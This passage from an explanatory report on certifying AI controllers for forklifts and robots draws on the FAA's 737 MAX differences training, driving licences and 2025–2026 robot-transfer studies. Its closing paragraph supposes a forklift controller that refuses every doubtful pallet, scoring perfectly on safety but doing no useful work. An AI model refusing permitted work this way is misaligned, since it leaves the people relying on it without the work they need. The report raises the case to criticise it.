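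A master table then gives the overall requirement for each pair of aircraft, set by the highest level in any row. The board also considers the differences together, because many small ones can add up to more than a pilot could safely learn from a short course. Versions of an aircraft approved under the same design certificate share a type rating if the overall training level is D or below. Level E usually means a separate type rating.

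The master table lists each direction of a switch between two aircraft separately. In the FAA's sample, pilots who move from the first aircraft to the second need Level A training, while pilots who move from the second to the first need Level B. For another pair, the board has evaluated only one direction, and the other is marked "Not Evaluated". The forklift rule has no equivalent, although the tip-over example suggests that direction matters for trucks too.

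The FAA can also test for transfer directly. To compare handling, the board picks pilots who are current on the base aircraft but untrained on the candidate. They fly a set of manoeuvres in the base aircraft, then repeat them in the candidate. If they perform acceptably, the two aircraft are similar enough for Level B, C or D. Otherwise, the candidate goes to Level E. In another test, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed differences course, pass a check, and then fly realistic trips with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The test includes these trips because a check samples a pilot's skills only in "a limited and highly structured environment".

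This is a much better method than asking an employer to decide whether two trucks differ. But the manufacturer still draws up the first list of differences, and the FAA assigns no level to a difference that doesn't affect flight safety or the pilot's knowledge, skills or abilities. A manufacturer can therefore shorten the training by persuading the board that a change doesn't matter to pilots.

### How the 737 MAX training left out MCAS

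Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737 Next Generation (NG). The new engines were larger and mounted further forward and higher up, which made the nose tend to pitch up in certain manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software that the NG did not have, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

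Boeing stood to gain from a short list of differences. In the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company admitted that its design objectives for the MAX included training no more demanding than Level B. In 2014 one Boeing technical pilot wrote to another that "nothing can jepordize [sic] level b". A pilot could complete a Level B course on a tablet within hours. For Level D, the pilot would have had to travel to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and the airline would have lost the pilot's flying time. With Level B training, airlines that already flew the NG would save a lot of money by buying the MAX instead of a rival aircraft.

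In June 2015 Boeing briefed the FAA group that sets pilot training, saying that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification and passengers should never experience. At that stage MCAS worked between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8, or 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so that it covered nearly all the aircraft's flying speeds, including those around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who assess airworthiness about the change but not the training group, which had different staff and managers. In August 2016 the training group gave the MAX a provisional Level B.

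The FAA's tests did not reveal the change. An FAA report on the 737 records that the board did the handling comparison and the trial of the differences course in July and August 2016, under an earlier version of its guidance. The training group still believed that MCAS operated only in high-speed turns. The test flights presumably gave pilots no reason to check how MCAS would respond to a faulty sensor at low speed, since nobody designing the flights knew it could activate then.

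In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing has admitted that the two then withheld what they knew from the training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud charges in 2022. In January 2017 Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Airlines started flying the MAX that May, and their pilots' differences training did not mention MCAS.

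A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The missing training was only one of several causes. In their report, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed the design, Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight. The aircraft had two of the sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, which no course could have changed. Boeing made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". After the first crash, Boeing sent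 airlines a written message about MCAS, roughly what a Level A course would provide, but it did not prevent the second. Simulator practice might have helped more, but it is hard to know whether it would have been enough.

Boeing has denied that it hid MCAS. In 2020 it told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. This is compatible with what Boeing later admitted, because the training group knew that MCAS existed but was wrong about when it would act. In January 2019, three months after the first crash, Boeing was still arguing that the MCAS differences "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Under the FAA's method, such a difference needs no training. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that a court dismissed the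 criminal charge in November 2025, and that an appeals court rejected the families' challenges in 2026.

The FAA eventually went well beyond Level B. AINonline's *FAA Issues Draft Report on 737 Max Training* (2020) describes a proposal for every MAX pilot to train in a full-flight simulator, including a demonstration of MCAS activating. The FAA also added ground and simulator training for pilots of the older NG, because the two aircraft have similar crew warnings, air data systems and stabilizer trim. A differences course covers only what is new, so pilots carry any gaps in their training on the old aircraft over to the new one.

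The FAA now tells evaluators to choose a base aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the changes accumulated over the design's life. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified in 1967. If evaluators compare each version only with the one before, each change may look small even as the total difference from the original grows.

### Licences that depend on the test vehicle

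Commercial driving licences handle differences between vehicles more simply. US federal rules sort heavy lorries and buses into groups, mainly by weight and by whether they pull a heavy trailer, and a driver takes the practical test in a vehicle from the right group. The equipment on that vehicle then limits the licence. A driver who takes the test in a lorry with an automatic gearbox may not drive a commercial vehicle with a manual one, and a driver who takes it in a vehicle without air brakes may not drive commercial vehicles that have them. The driver can remove either restriction by passing a test in a vehicle with the missing equipment.

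A commercial licence puts the burden of proof on the driver, who may not use certain equipment until an examiner has seen them use it. Under the forklift rule, extra training is due only once someone notices a difference, so an employer who overlooks it will let the driver carry on. The licence restrictions also apply in only one direction when the skills carry over in only one direction. A driver who passes in a manual lorry can drive an automatic, because an automatic removes a task and adds little that is new.

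However, a licence can carry only a few restrictions of this kind, and regulators must choose them in advance. A driver who passes the test in a diesel lorry can move to a battery-electric one without any restriction to account for regenerative braking, which may slow the vehicle as soon as the driver lifts off the accelerator. Most drivers probably adapt within a few minutes. Crane certificates also use broad categories and leave the employer to deal with the remaining differences between machines.

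A regulator could copy this approach for AI controllers fairly easily by limiting permission to machines with the same sensors, grippers and brakes as the one in the test. Choosing which equipment to list would be harder. Regulators picked air brakes and gearboxes because they understood how human drivers use them, but they have much less experience of what causes a learned model to make mistakes.

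### What these rules assume about people

A list of differences between machines can be short only if nearly everything else stays the same, and much of that is the operator. A worker who moves to a reach truck has the same eyes, hands and sense of balance as before, and has known since childhood that badly stacked things fall over. Trainers don't have to teach this again for each truck, and OSHA's training topics don't include it. Similarly, in the FAA's handling comparison, a small group of test pilots can represent thousands of others because people with similar training tend to find the same things difficult.

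When an engineer copies an AI controller to a new machine, the controller gets that machine's sensors and actuators. A forklift trainer wouldn't list the driver's eyesight as a difference between two trucks, because the driver brings the same eyes to both. For an AI controller, the list of differences would have to include camera resolution, which caused the failure in Li and colleagues' example. It might also have to include camera height and the delay between a command and the movement. Until experiments have shown what a given model carries over from one machine to another, nobody can safely leave other differences off the list.

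These rules also depend on someone listing the differences correctly. With forklifts this is often reasonable to expect, because a manager can see that one truck has a seat and the other doesn't. MCAS was harder to spot because it was software, it stayed inactive on most flights, and Boeing changed it after describing it to the people responsible for training. Two versions of an AI controller are likely to have differences that are at least as hard to see. The developer is best placed to look for them, but could have the same financial reason as Boeing to find few.

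People can sometimes make up for an incomplete list of differences between machines. A driver who feels a strange truck respond oddly can slow down, try the controls in an empty aisle and ask a colleague. The pilots of the two MAX aircraft had no chance to do this because they met the unlisted difference in an emergency shortly after take-off. An AI controller might not detect that anything was unfamiliar, and could keep working at full speed as it did on its previous machine. Its certifier would therefore need a more complete list than a human operator's trainer does. The developer would also have to report later changes to whoever sets the tests, since telling a different part of the FAA did little good in Boeing's case.

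## Whether AI skills carry over between machines and tasks

How much a certifier could leave off the list of differences between two machines depends on which of an AI controller's skills carry over from one to the other. Researchers measure this by training a model on some robots and tasks, testing it on others and counting the successes. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In one experiment, a model did almost as well on a new arm as on the arm it had trained on. In another, moving a camera cut the success rate from 94% to 16%.

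### Training one model on many robots

Turning the third joint by 30 degrees might raise one robot arm and twist another, so a model can't just replay one robot's recordings on a different robot. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023), a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from many robots and trained models called RT-X on them. Many developers of general-purpose controllers have since trained models on larger pooled collections.

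In *π0.7* (2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data included recordings of people steering several kinds of robots. To these usual recordings, the team added earlier models' attempts (including failures), videos of people doing chores, and material from the internet. The prompt with each robot example names the task and can also give the attempt's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. These labels let the model learn from clumsy recordings without copying them, because the user can later ask for fast, high-quality work. When the team left the labels out, adding lower-quality data could make the model worse.

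Other developers make the robots look more alike to the model. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), the model specifies where the gripper should go, and the arm's own software works out the joint angles. Zha (2026), in *LAP*, writes the movements in ordinary language, so that the robot data resembles the text the model first learned from.

In these experiments, "transfer" means succeeding with a robot body, object, place, instruction or task that was missing from the training data. Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no training examples of the new case, but the case is often less new than it sounds. Physical Intelligence's best-known test used a laundry task on a robot whose training data covered other tasks but not laundry. A comparable worker would have driven a reach truck and stacked drums with a counterbalance truck,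 but never stacked drums with a reach truck.

### Results on new bodies

Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding on light two-armed robots, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are larger, heavier and harder to steer precisely. The company's π0.7 model folded T-shirts on the UR5e pair with 80% success. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded shirts on that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People in the recordings often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but on the UR5e pair the model gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better.

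This is some of the best evidence that a controller can adapt a skill to a new body as a person would. But the test was the developer's own, and matching people's first attempts is a low standard for a certificate, since an employer would not authorize a forklift driver who failed one lift in five. Ai and colleagues also found that skills are harder to transfer between robots whose bodies differ more. Given table-setting recordings from several kinds of robot, an earlier model, π0.5, could set a table on a robot for which it had no such recordings. It did very badly at packing a bag when all the recordings of that task came from one larger robot.

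Success is usually lower when the model has not seen the robot's body before. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success over 1,000 attempts on ten unfamiliar robots, compared with 7.1% for the best competing method. The model succeeded about 61% of the time when the objects or their positions varied, but only 15% when the goal varied and 18% on long tasks. Zha reports average success of just over 50% on unfamiliar robots, roughly twice that of the strongest earlier models.

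The smallest loss came when the model commanded gripper positions. Researchers trained it on a UR3 arm, which has six joints, and moved it to a Flexiv arm, which has seven. Average success over six tasks fell from 63.9% to 62.2%, percentages consistent with 30 attempts per task. But the researchers kept the scene the same and did not use the external camera, which removed two of the most likely sources of failure. The result shows that the extra joint did little harm, but the experiment did not test a change of viewpoint.

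Short videos of another robot can also help a model, even without a record of that robot's commands. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), researchers gave a model 10 to 20 minutes of video of a different two-armed robot doing tasks that were new to the model. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. Progress scores include partial completion, so a controller that lifts a pallet and then drops it could still score well.

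### Results on new tasks

Changing the task can lower a model's success rate more than changing the robot arm. RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 robot tasks that researchers can run in simulation. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained on two of those tasks succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on one and 7 of 10 on the other. On the rest of the benchmark, it succeeded in 6 of 520 attempts. The researchers attribute much of this to the length of RoboDojo's tasks, but a certifier who saw results from only the two trained tasks would have had no sign that the model would fail on the others.

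Averages over many tasks can mislead in the same way. *ReWeave* (2026) reports 58% success on RoboDojo for a system that its developers tuned on the tasks beforehand. In the group of tasks meant to test generalization, the system stacked bowls 9 times out of 10 but never folded clothes, hung mugs, swept blocks or packed objects into a box. A commentary on public rankings, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, found that different rankings put different models first, even for picking things up and putting them down.

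### Moved cameras, moved objects and new wording

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, by changing the tasks in seven ways. They moved the outside camera, started the arm in a different pose, rearranged the objects, reworded the instructions, and altered the lighting, the background and the image quality. Several later papers report scores on the same test.

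| Model | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Fei and colleagues, 2025) | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues, 2025) | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues, 2025) | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |

Under unchanged conditions, the three 2025 models had scored 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.1%. The newer models, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026), are much more robust, but to different changes. The arm's starting position barely affects ΔWAM, but it does worse than π0 when the objects move. Its overall score of 87.8% does not show this unevenness. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is even more uneven. It ranked fourth of fourteen overall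 and had the best score on noisy images, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

One remedy seems to be a camera on the robot's wrist, which keeps roughly the same view of the gripper wherever the outside camera is placed. After the outside camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. An integrator could try this on a forklift by putting a camera on the fork carriage, so that a pallet looks much the same from one truck to the next.

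Rewording the instructions hurt performance less than most of the other changes, apparently because the models had learned which movement goes with which scene instead of following the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked models for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always called for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup. A warehouse controller with this flaw might pass every test on the usual pallet, then fetch that same pallet when someone ordered a different one.

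### Language models directing robots

The general knowledge in large language models did not help a robot much in an October 2025 test, although it ought to help with instructions and unfamiliar tasks. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models controlling a small wheeled robot with no arms. Each model made five attempts at each of six office errands, such as delivering butter and waiting until the recipient had taken it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs (12 of 30), while three people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. A Google DeepMind model with extra training for robots completed 27% (8 of 30), so the extra training brought no visible benefit.

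The models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels, a failure that is especially relevant to moving a controller between machines. A person steering the robot can see the wheels, but a model may need a written description. Developers now routinely supply such facts. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots with human-written notes that could cover joint limits, camera positions and safety constraints. But Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every constraint of a more complex machine. Certifiers also have to check the notes, since a wrong line about fork height could be as dangerous as a fault in the model.

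Newer models are much better at getting an unfamiliar machine to work. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight staff who were not robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, and the team that could use the company's Claude model took about half as long as the team without it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. Over three trials, the model took an average of under 10 minutes to complete four jobs, mainly programming ones such as connecting to the camera, that had taken the faster human team three hours. It still could not push the ball back, because it did not correct its pushes well enough as the ball rolled off course.

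Slow handling tasks suit these models better. In *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model positions a virtual gripper over the camera image, checks the position visually, and only then sends the real gripper there. GPT-6 Astra, with no training on either robot, completed all 60 attempts at six simulated tasks with one robot arm, then 24 of 25 real attempts with a quite different robot, an arm on a wheeled base, at jobs such as folding a towel and switching on a lamp. This is probably the strongest result so far for using one controller across both robots and tasks. But the method requires that nothing move while the model thinks, and each simulated attempt could last an hour or more, so it would be very poorly suited to a forklift in a shared aisle.

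The same models are uneven on harder or faster work. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 22% on RoboDojo, better than any publicly available robot model, but it almost always failed some tasks that those models could often do. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports 92% success at following spoken-style directions through buildings, but 38.7% at household jobs that combined driving and handling, even with a learned robot model assisting. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models failed every task in the main test, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 32% of an easier set.

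Most of the failures are now physical. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four 2026 models. Three followed instructions almost perfectly, but all four scored lowest on general handling. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra write down its intention before each movement on 12 benchmarks, then classified the movements that failed. The most common problem was grasping, usually because the gripper closed slightly to one side of the object or at the wrong depth, except on tasks with tight tolerances, where it was alignment. Astra recovered from 58% of all its failed movements before the attempt ended, but from only about a third of the alignment failures.

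Only 0.2% of the failed movements involved the wrong object, order or category. This figure may overstate Astra's improvement on the models that went for the soup, because Du and colleagues judged each movement against the intention that Astra had written down. If Astra had misread the order but carried out its written intention correctly, the movement would have counted as a success. In about one in ten grasp failures, the model dropped the object and went on lifting or carrying with an empty gripper, which would worry a warehouse manager.

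These figures will soon be out of date. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine language models on real robot arms and found that none was yet precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of movements. But it also estimated that performance doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. At that rate, a list of the skills a controller can transfer might be obsolete before a certifier had finished checking it. The overall pattern is more stable than the figures. Knowledge of what a job requires transfers between machines fairly well, while the fine control needed to do it transfers less well.

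### Whether human machine types suit AI

A machine type is a group of machines similar enough that competence on one is accepted as competence on the others. People grouped forklifts by what matters to a driver, such as where the driver sits and how the truck balances, but an AI controller may be sensitive to other differences.

If two counterbalance trucks of the same make have cameras 1 metre and 2 metres above the pallet, then from 4 metres away the lower camera looks down at the pallet at 14 degrees and the higher one at 27 degrees. A driver would adjust to a higher seat automatically, but a change of viewpoint severely reduced the performance of some models in the LIBERO-Plus tests. Delay can matter just as much. If one truck takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond to a brake command, it travels an extra 40 centimetres at 2 metres per second before it begins to slow. A driver notices the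 lag at the first corner, but a controller that has learned to expect the shorter delay may keep braking late.

The reverse also happens. An operator who steers arms joint by joint would presumably need some practice to go from six joints to seven, yet the change barely affected the UR3 model's performance. In the *SkelWAM* experiment, success among seven-joint arms ranged from 19% to 62%, so a certificate for "seven-joint arms" would have covered some robots on which the model was about three times as likely to succeed as on others. The model succeeded 59% of the time on the one continuum robot, which bends along its length and has no ordinary joints. That was above the average for the industrial arms. One robot is weak evidence about continuum robots in general, but a person sorting the ten robots by appearance would probably not have predicted that result.

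Grouping machines by the controller's test results would therefore be safer than grouping them by shape. The FAA similarly groups aircraft partly by how pilots perform in them. Each grouping would apply to only one AI model, and perhaps only one version of it, because a new version might be less sensitive to camera height but more sensitive to something else. Two developers with controllers for the same ten trucks could group them into different types. That would be awkward for employers, particularly those used to a single licence category such as "reach truck".

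### Claims that hold only for what was tested

In the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues propose replacing general statements about what a robot can do with narrower claims. A claim that a robot is trustworthy should hold only for a stated system configuration, set of tasks, embodiment, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. The configuration includes the model version, the control software and the sensors. The authority structure sets out what the robot may do without asking, and who can restrict it, stop it or take over. In a warehouse, a claim might cover version 4.2 moving sealed cartons on standard pallets, using a specified type of truck in specified aisles with a supervisor on call, and list the tests that support it.

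The survey grades such claims from T0 to T5.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet; there may be an impressive demonstration, with unreported help or failures |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and space, under continuous supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to step in |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recognizing when to stop or ask for help |
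| T4 | Several tasks in a validated setting, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays valid while models, tasks and sites change, through controlled updates and repeated review |

The example for T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified goods within validated workspaces and payloads. That claim would not extend to new tools or untested kinds of object. The level can't be higher than the weakest of the safety-critical areas assessed, which include capability, physical safeguards, evidence and management in use. A very capable general-purpose model with poor monitoring might therefore stay at T1 or T2, while a limited machine with thorough testing could reach T4. Digit's tote handling in Georgia would be hard to place above T2, because its makers and users have not published how often people have to step in.

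The proposal suits AI controllers because it states explicitly what a human operator's certificate can assume. Yang and colleagues say, for example, that understanding of a task may carry over between robots, but that geometry, payload, sensing, braking, contact forces and safety thresholds depend on the robot's body. Evidence that a controller can do a job on a new body does not show that it will recover safely when the job goes wrong.

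The survey says the levels are not a certification scheme. They have no pass marks, so someone would have to set those separately for warehouses, hospitals and building sites. Claims could also become so narrow that any minor change, such as a new label printer, would void them. The survey proposes analysing each change and repeating only the affected tests, with a fuller evaluation when the body or core behaviour changes. A certifier would need to know which evidence a transfer invalidates, but the survey leaves that problem to future research.

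### From a counterbalance truck to a reach truck

Suppose a warehouse manager wants to copy a controller from a counterbalance truck to a reach truck, and the controller has a T3 claim for moving pallets on the counterbalance truck. Copying the software does not transfer the claim, but some of the evidence behind it might still apply to the reach truck.

| Test passed on the counterbalance truck | What is different on the reach truck | Carry over or repeat? |
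|---|---|---|
| Understanding a job order | Nothing, if the model version is the same | Carry over, with a short check |
| Choosing a route and keeping exits clear | Narrower truck, different aisles | Carry over for shared routes; repeat in new aisles |
| Recognizing pallets, labels and damage | Camera height and angle; mast and forks in view | Repeat |
| Lining up the forks | Forks that slide out; higher shelves; more sway | Repeat in full |
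| Keeping the load stable | Balance changes as the forks extend and rise | Repeat in full |
| Steering and stopping | Turning circle, braking, delay after a command | Repeat in full |
| Stopping for people | Scanner position and stopping distance | Recalculate the protective fields and repeat |
| Noticing trouble and asking for help | New kinds of trouble, such as a pallet caught high in the racking | Repeat, with faults staged on purpose |

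Only the job order carries over almost entirely. It still needs checking, because a model that relies on how the scene looks may stop following orders properly when the scene changes. Orders for unusual pallets would test this better than orders for the usual one.

The fork tests need the most work. If the mast leans by half a degree, the forks shift by about 2.6 centimetres at a height of 3 metres and by 7 centimetres at 8 metres, which could be enough to miss the opening in a pallet. GPT-6 Astra recovered least often from alignment errors like this. The sliding forks also need a command that the old truck didn't have. If the controller specifies only where the fork tips should go and conventional software works out how to get them there, the switch might resemble the one from the UR3 to the Flexiv. If the controller drives each motor itself, the developer will almost certainly have to retrain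 it.

Testing the changes one at a time would help engineers find the cause of a failure. They could raise the camera on the old truck first, for example. But the reach truck brings all the changes together, and Fei and colleagues offer a way to measure whether two changes make each other worse. Write *s*₀ for the success rate with no change, *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the rates with each change alone, and *s*₁₂ for the rate with both. On their definition, the changes don't interact if

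*s*₁₂ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ / *s*₀

Suppose the controller succeeds 95% of the time on the old truck, 80% with only the camera raised and 85% with only the forks changed. If the two changes don't interact, it should succeed about 72% of the time with both. If the measured rate is 50%, the combination is causing failures that neither separate test revealed. Whatever the separate results, the certifier would need to finish by testing the controller on the complete reach truck.

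A controller moving from the reach truck to the counterbalance truck would need a separate table. It would have practised at greater heights, but might have learned to rely on sliding the forks out where the counterbalance truck has to drive forward.

### How the combinations multiply

Testing one switch between two trucks is manageable, but a logistics company that wants one controller for 12 tasks on 5 kinds of machine at 20 sites has 12 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 combinations to test. At 50 attempts each, that is 60,000 attempts, and a convincing test may well need more. If the developer releases four versions a year and the company repeats every test for each version, the total reaches 240,000 attempts a year. In theory, human operators present the same number of combinations, but trainers can skip most of them because they know roughly which skills people carry over between machines and tasks.

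Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of conditions. Here, that would mean testing each task once at every site and once on every machine, and each machine once at every site. A careful plan can do this with 240 combinations, a fifth of the total. It would probably catch a task that fails on one machine, or a machine that fails at one site. It could miss a fault that needs all three conditions, such as a reach truck that misplaces only drums, and only under one building's skylights.

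Grouping cuts the number much further. If the 12 tasks fall into 4 families, the machines into 2 groups and the sites into 3, there are 24 combinations and 1,200 attempts, plus a local check at each of the 20 sites. This works only if the members of each group behave alike. An assessor who used bowl-stacking to represent *ReWeave*'s generalization tasks would have seen 9 successes in 10 attempts and passed the whole group, including four tasks at which the system never succeeded.

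Yang and colleagues recommend grouping test scenarios by what causes the failure, so that testers don't mistake many versions of one problem for broad coverage. In a warehouse, tasks that need tight alignment, such as sliding pallets into racking, would form one family, and tasks that need a secure grip on loose goods would form another, even if both happen at the same workstation. In each family, the certifier could then test the task that looks hardest and a few others picked at random, and split the family if the results were far apart.

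## What an operating test can show about an AI controller

A practical forklift test usually takes less than an hour. The driver inspects the truck, follows a marked course, lifts a pallet into racking, brings it down again and parks, while an examiner watches for mistakes. An AI controller could attempt the same course, and a certifier could add the hardest tasks from each family. But an examiner who passes a human driver relies on far more than the test itself, and much of that additional evidence doesn't apply to a controller.

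### Why a short test works for people

Ten lifts without a mistake are weak evidence by themselves. A driver who makes mistakes on 26% of lifts would still complete ten without a mistake about one time in twenty. Examiners discount that possibility because they have a good idea of what people who can do ten lifts without a mistake are like.

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, describe driver licensing as assuming that a test of some knowledge and a simple course is enough to assess the abilities a driver will need on any real road. This assumption mostly works for people. Nobody tests whether a forklift driver knows that glass breaks, or that a colleague who walks behind the racking is still there. The driver also has a strong interest in avoiding injury. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* notes that people are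 presumed, "rightly or wrongly", to have common sense, and argues that automated vehicles probably shouldn't be.

Age limits cover some of what the test leaves out. A blog post, *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016), points out that a licence requires both passing the test and "being 16", because the test comes nowhere near showing maturity, which includes recognizing that something is wrong, bringing the vehicle to a safe state and improvising when something odd happens. US child labour rules similarly bar people under 18 from driving forklifts in most workplaces. An AI model has no equivalent of age, and its hours of training data don't guarantee that it has learned to stop when a load starts creaking.

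For some jobs, the person who signs the authorization relies even more openly on trust. A University of Maryland thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, explains that the US Navy clears an aircraft through an engineering process for reducing risk, but qualifies a pilot largely on a commanding officer's trust in the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong.

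### Turning a human licence into requirements for software

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose a four-part procedure for finding what is left implicit in a human licence. They reason that if people need a licence to do a job, the licence is a good place to start when writing requirements for software that will do it.

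The certifier begins with what the licence tests, which Fisher and colleagues list as physical skill, knowledge of the work and the regulations, and a sense of which rules matter most. Software may need different tests for these qualities. A written exam works for people because their memories are limited, so they have to reason about the subject to answer. Software could memorize every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. The certifier should therefore set up situations that the software can handle only by using the knowledge.

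A licence also takes some human traits for granted. A pilot may recognize that a sound is bad without having heard it before, and doesn't want to crash. For an AI controller, the certifier has to write down these assumptions and decide how to check each one. Fisher and colleagues also think that some checks made on humans can be dropped, such as those for impulsiveness or a big ego. That may be too lenient for a model trained on recordings of people, since it could copy their haste along with their skill.

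The third part covers the law and justified exceptions to it. In the paper's example, the operator of a drone that is about to crash should tell air traffic control and fly it across a forbidden boundary into empty land, because obeying the boundary would bring it down among people. If the software contains explicit rules for such choices, engineers can check the rules. Otherwise, they have to stage the situations and see what the software does.

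Finally, the certifier examines the controls, which were designed for people. The design may rely on the operator having a hand, having a minimum reaction time, or noticing obvious faults. Fisher and colleagues observe that no rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings. Software that cannot sense a missing wing might detect only the instability and try a manoeuvre that needs both. The integrator can keep the human controls, add a second interface for the software, or replace the controls.

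### A forklift test, item by item

The procedure was meant for any job that people need a licence to do. Applied to a typical forklift test, it might produce the following list.

| Part of the test | What the examiner assumes about a driver | What to test in an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck | Will notice a bent fork or a pool of oil, listed or not | Staged faults, including some that no sensor measures directly |
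| Questions about capacity | Can apply a rule after learning it | Loads near the limit, off-centre loads and wrong labels |
| Driving the course | Sees well in ordinary light; wants to avoid a crash | The same course with glare, a wet floor and a dirty lens |
| Stacking a pallet | Knows that things topple; will stop at a strange noise | Split boards, torn wrapping and loads that shift during the lift |
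| Giving way to people | Understands a wave or a shout; doesn't want to hurt anyone | Dummies that step out, crouch or lean from a ladder; people signalling from a safe place |
| Following site rules | Will break a minor rule to prevent an injury | Staged conflicts between two rules |
| Parking | Knows why a fire door must stay clear | A usual parking space that is blocked, with a fire door nearby |

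A single line of a human test, such as the inspection, can include checks that aren't written down. A driver walks round the truck with a checklist of perhaps a dozen items, but would also report a missing wheel nut that wasn't on the list. A driverless truck might have no camera pointing at its own wheels. It is probably best for the employer to give the inspection to a person, but that condition should then be written into the controller's permission.

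Site rules need the most preparation before a test. OSHA's forklift standard requires drivers to slow down and sound the horn where they can't see round a corner, and to keep people from standing under raised forks. Suppose someone collapses in front of a truck, and the only way round is across a painted walkway. Most drivers would stop, then cross the line if a first-aider couldn't get through otherwise. Someone has to decide what a controller should do in this situation before testing it. Fisher and colleagues suggest ranking the bad outcomes, for example by treating any injury to a person as worse than any damage to property.

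Many forklifts have a seat switch or foot pedal that stops the truck if the driver leaves. An integrator who wires in an AI controller has to bypass this device or hold it down, which removes a check that someone is paying attention. A timer that stops the truck when the controller's commands arrive late would restore part of that check. Human drivers can also move their hands between levers only so fast, so a truck's designer may never have tried raising the mast, extending the forks and turning all within a tenth of a second.

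The test must also require a minimum rate of work. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that prevents every conflict by grounding all aircraft. A forklift controller that refused every doubtful pallet would score perfectly on safety but be useless, and the warehouse staff would soon find ways to override it.

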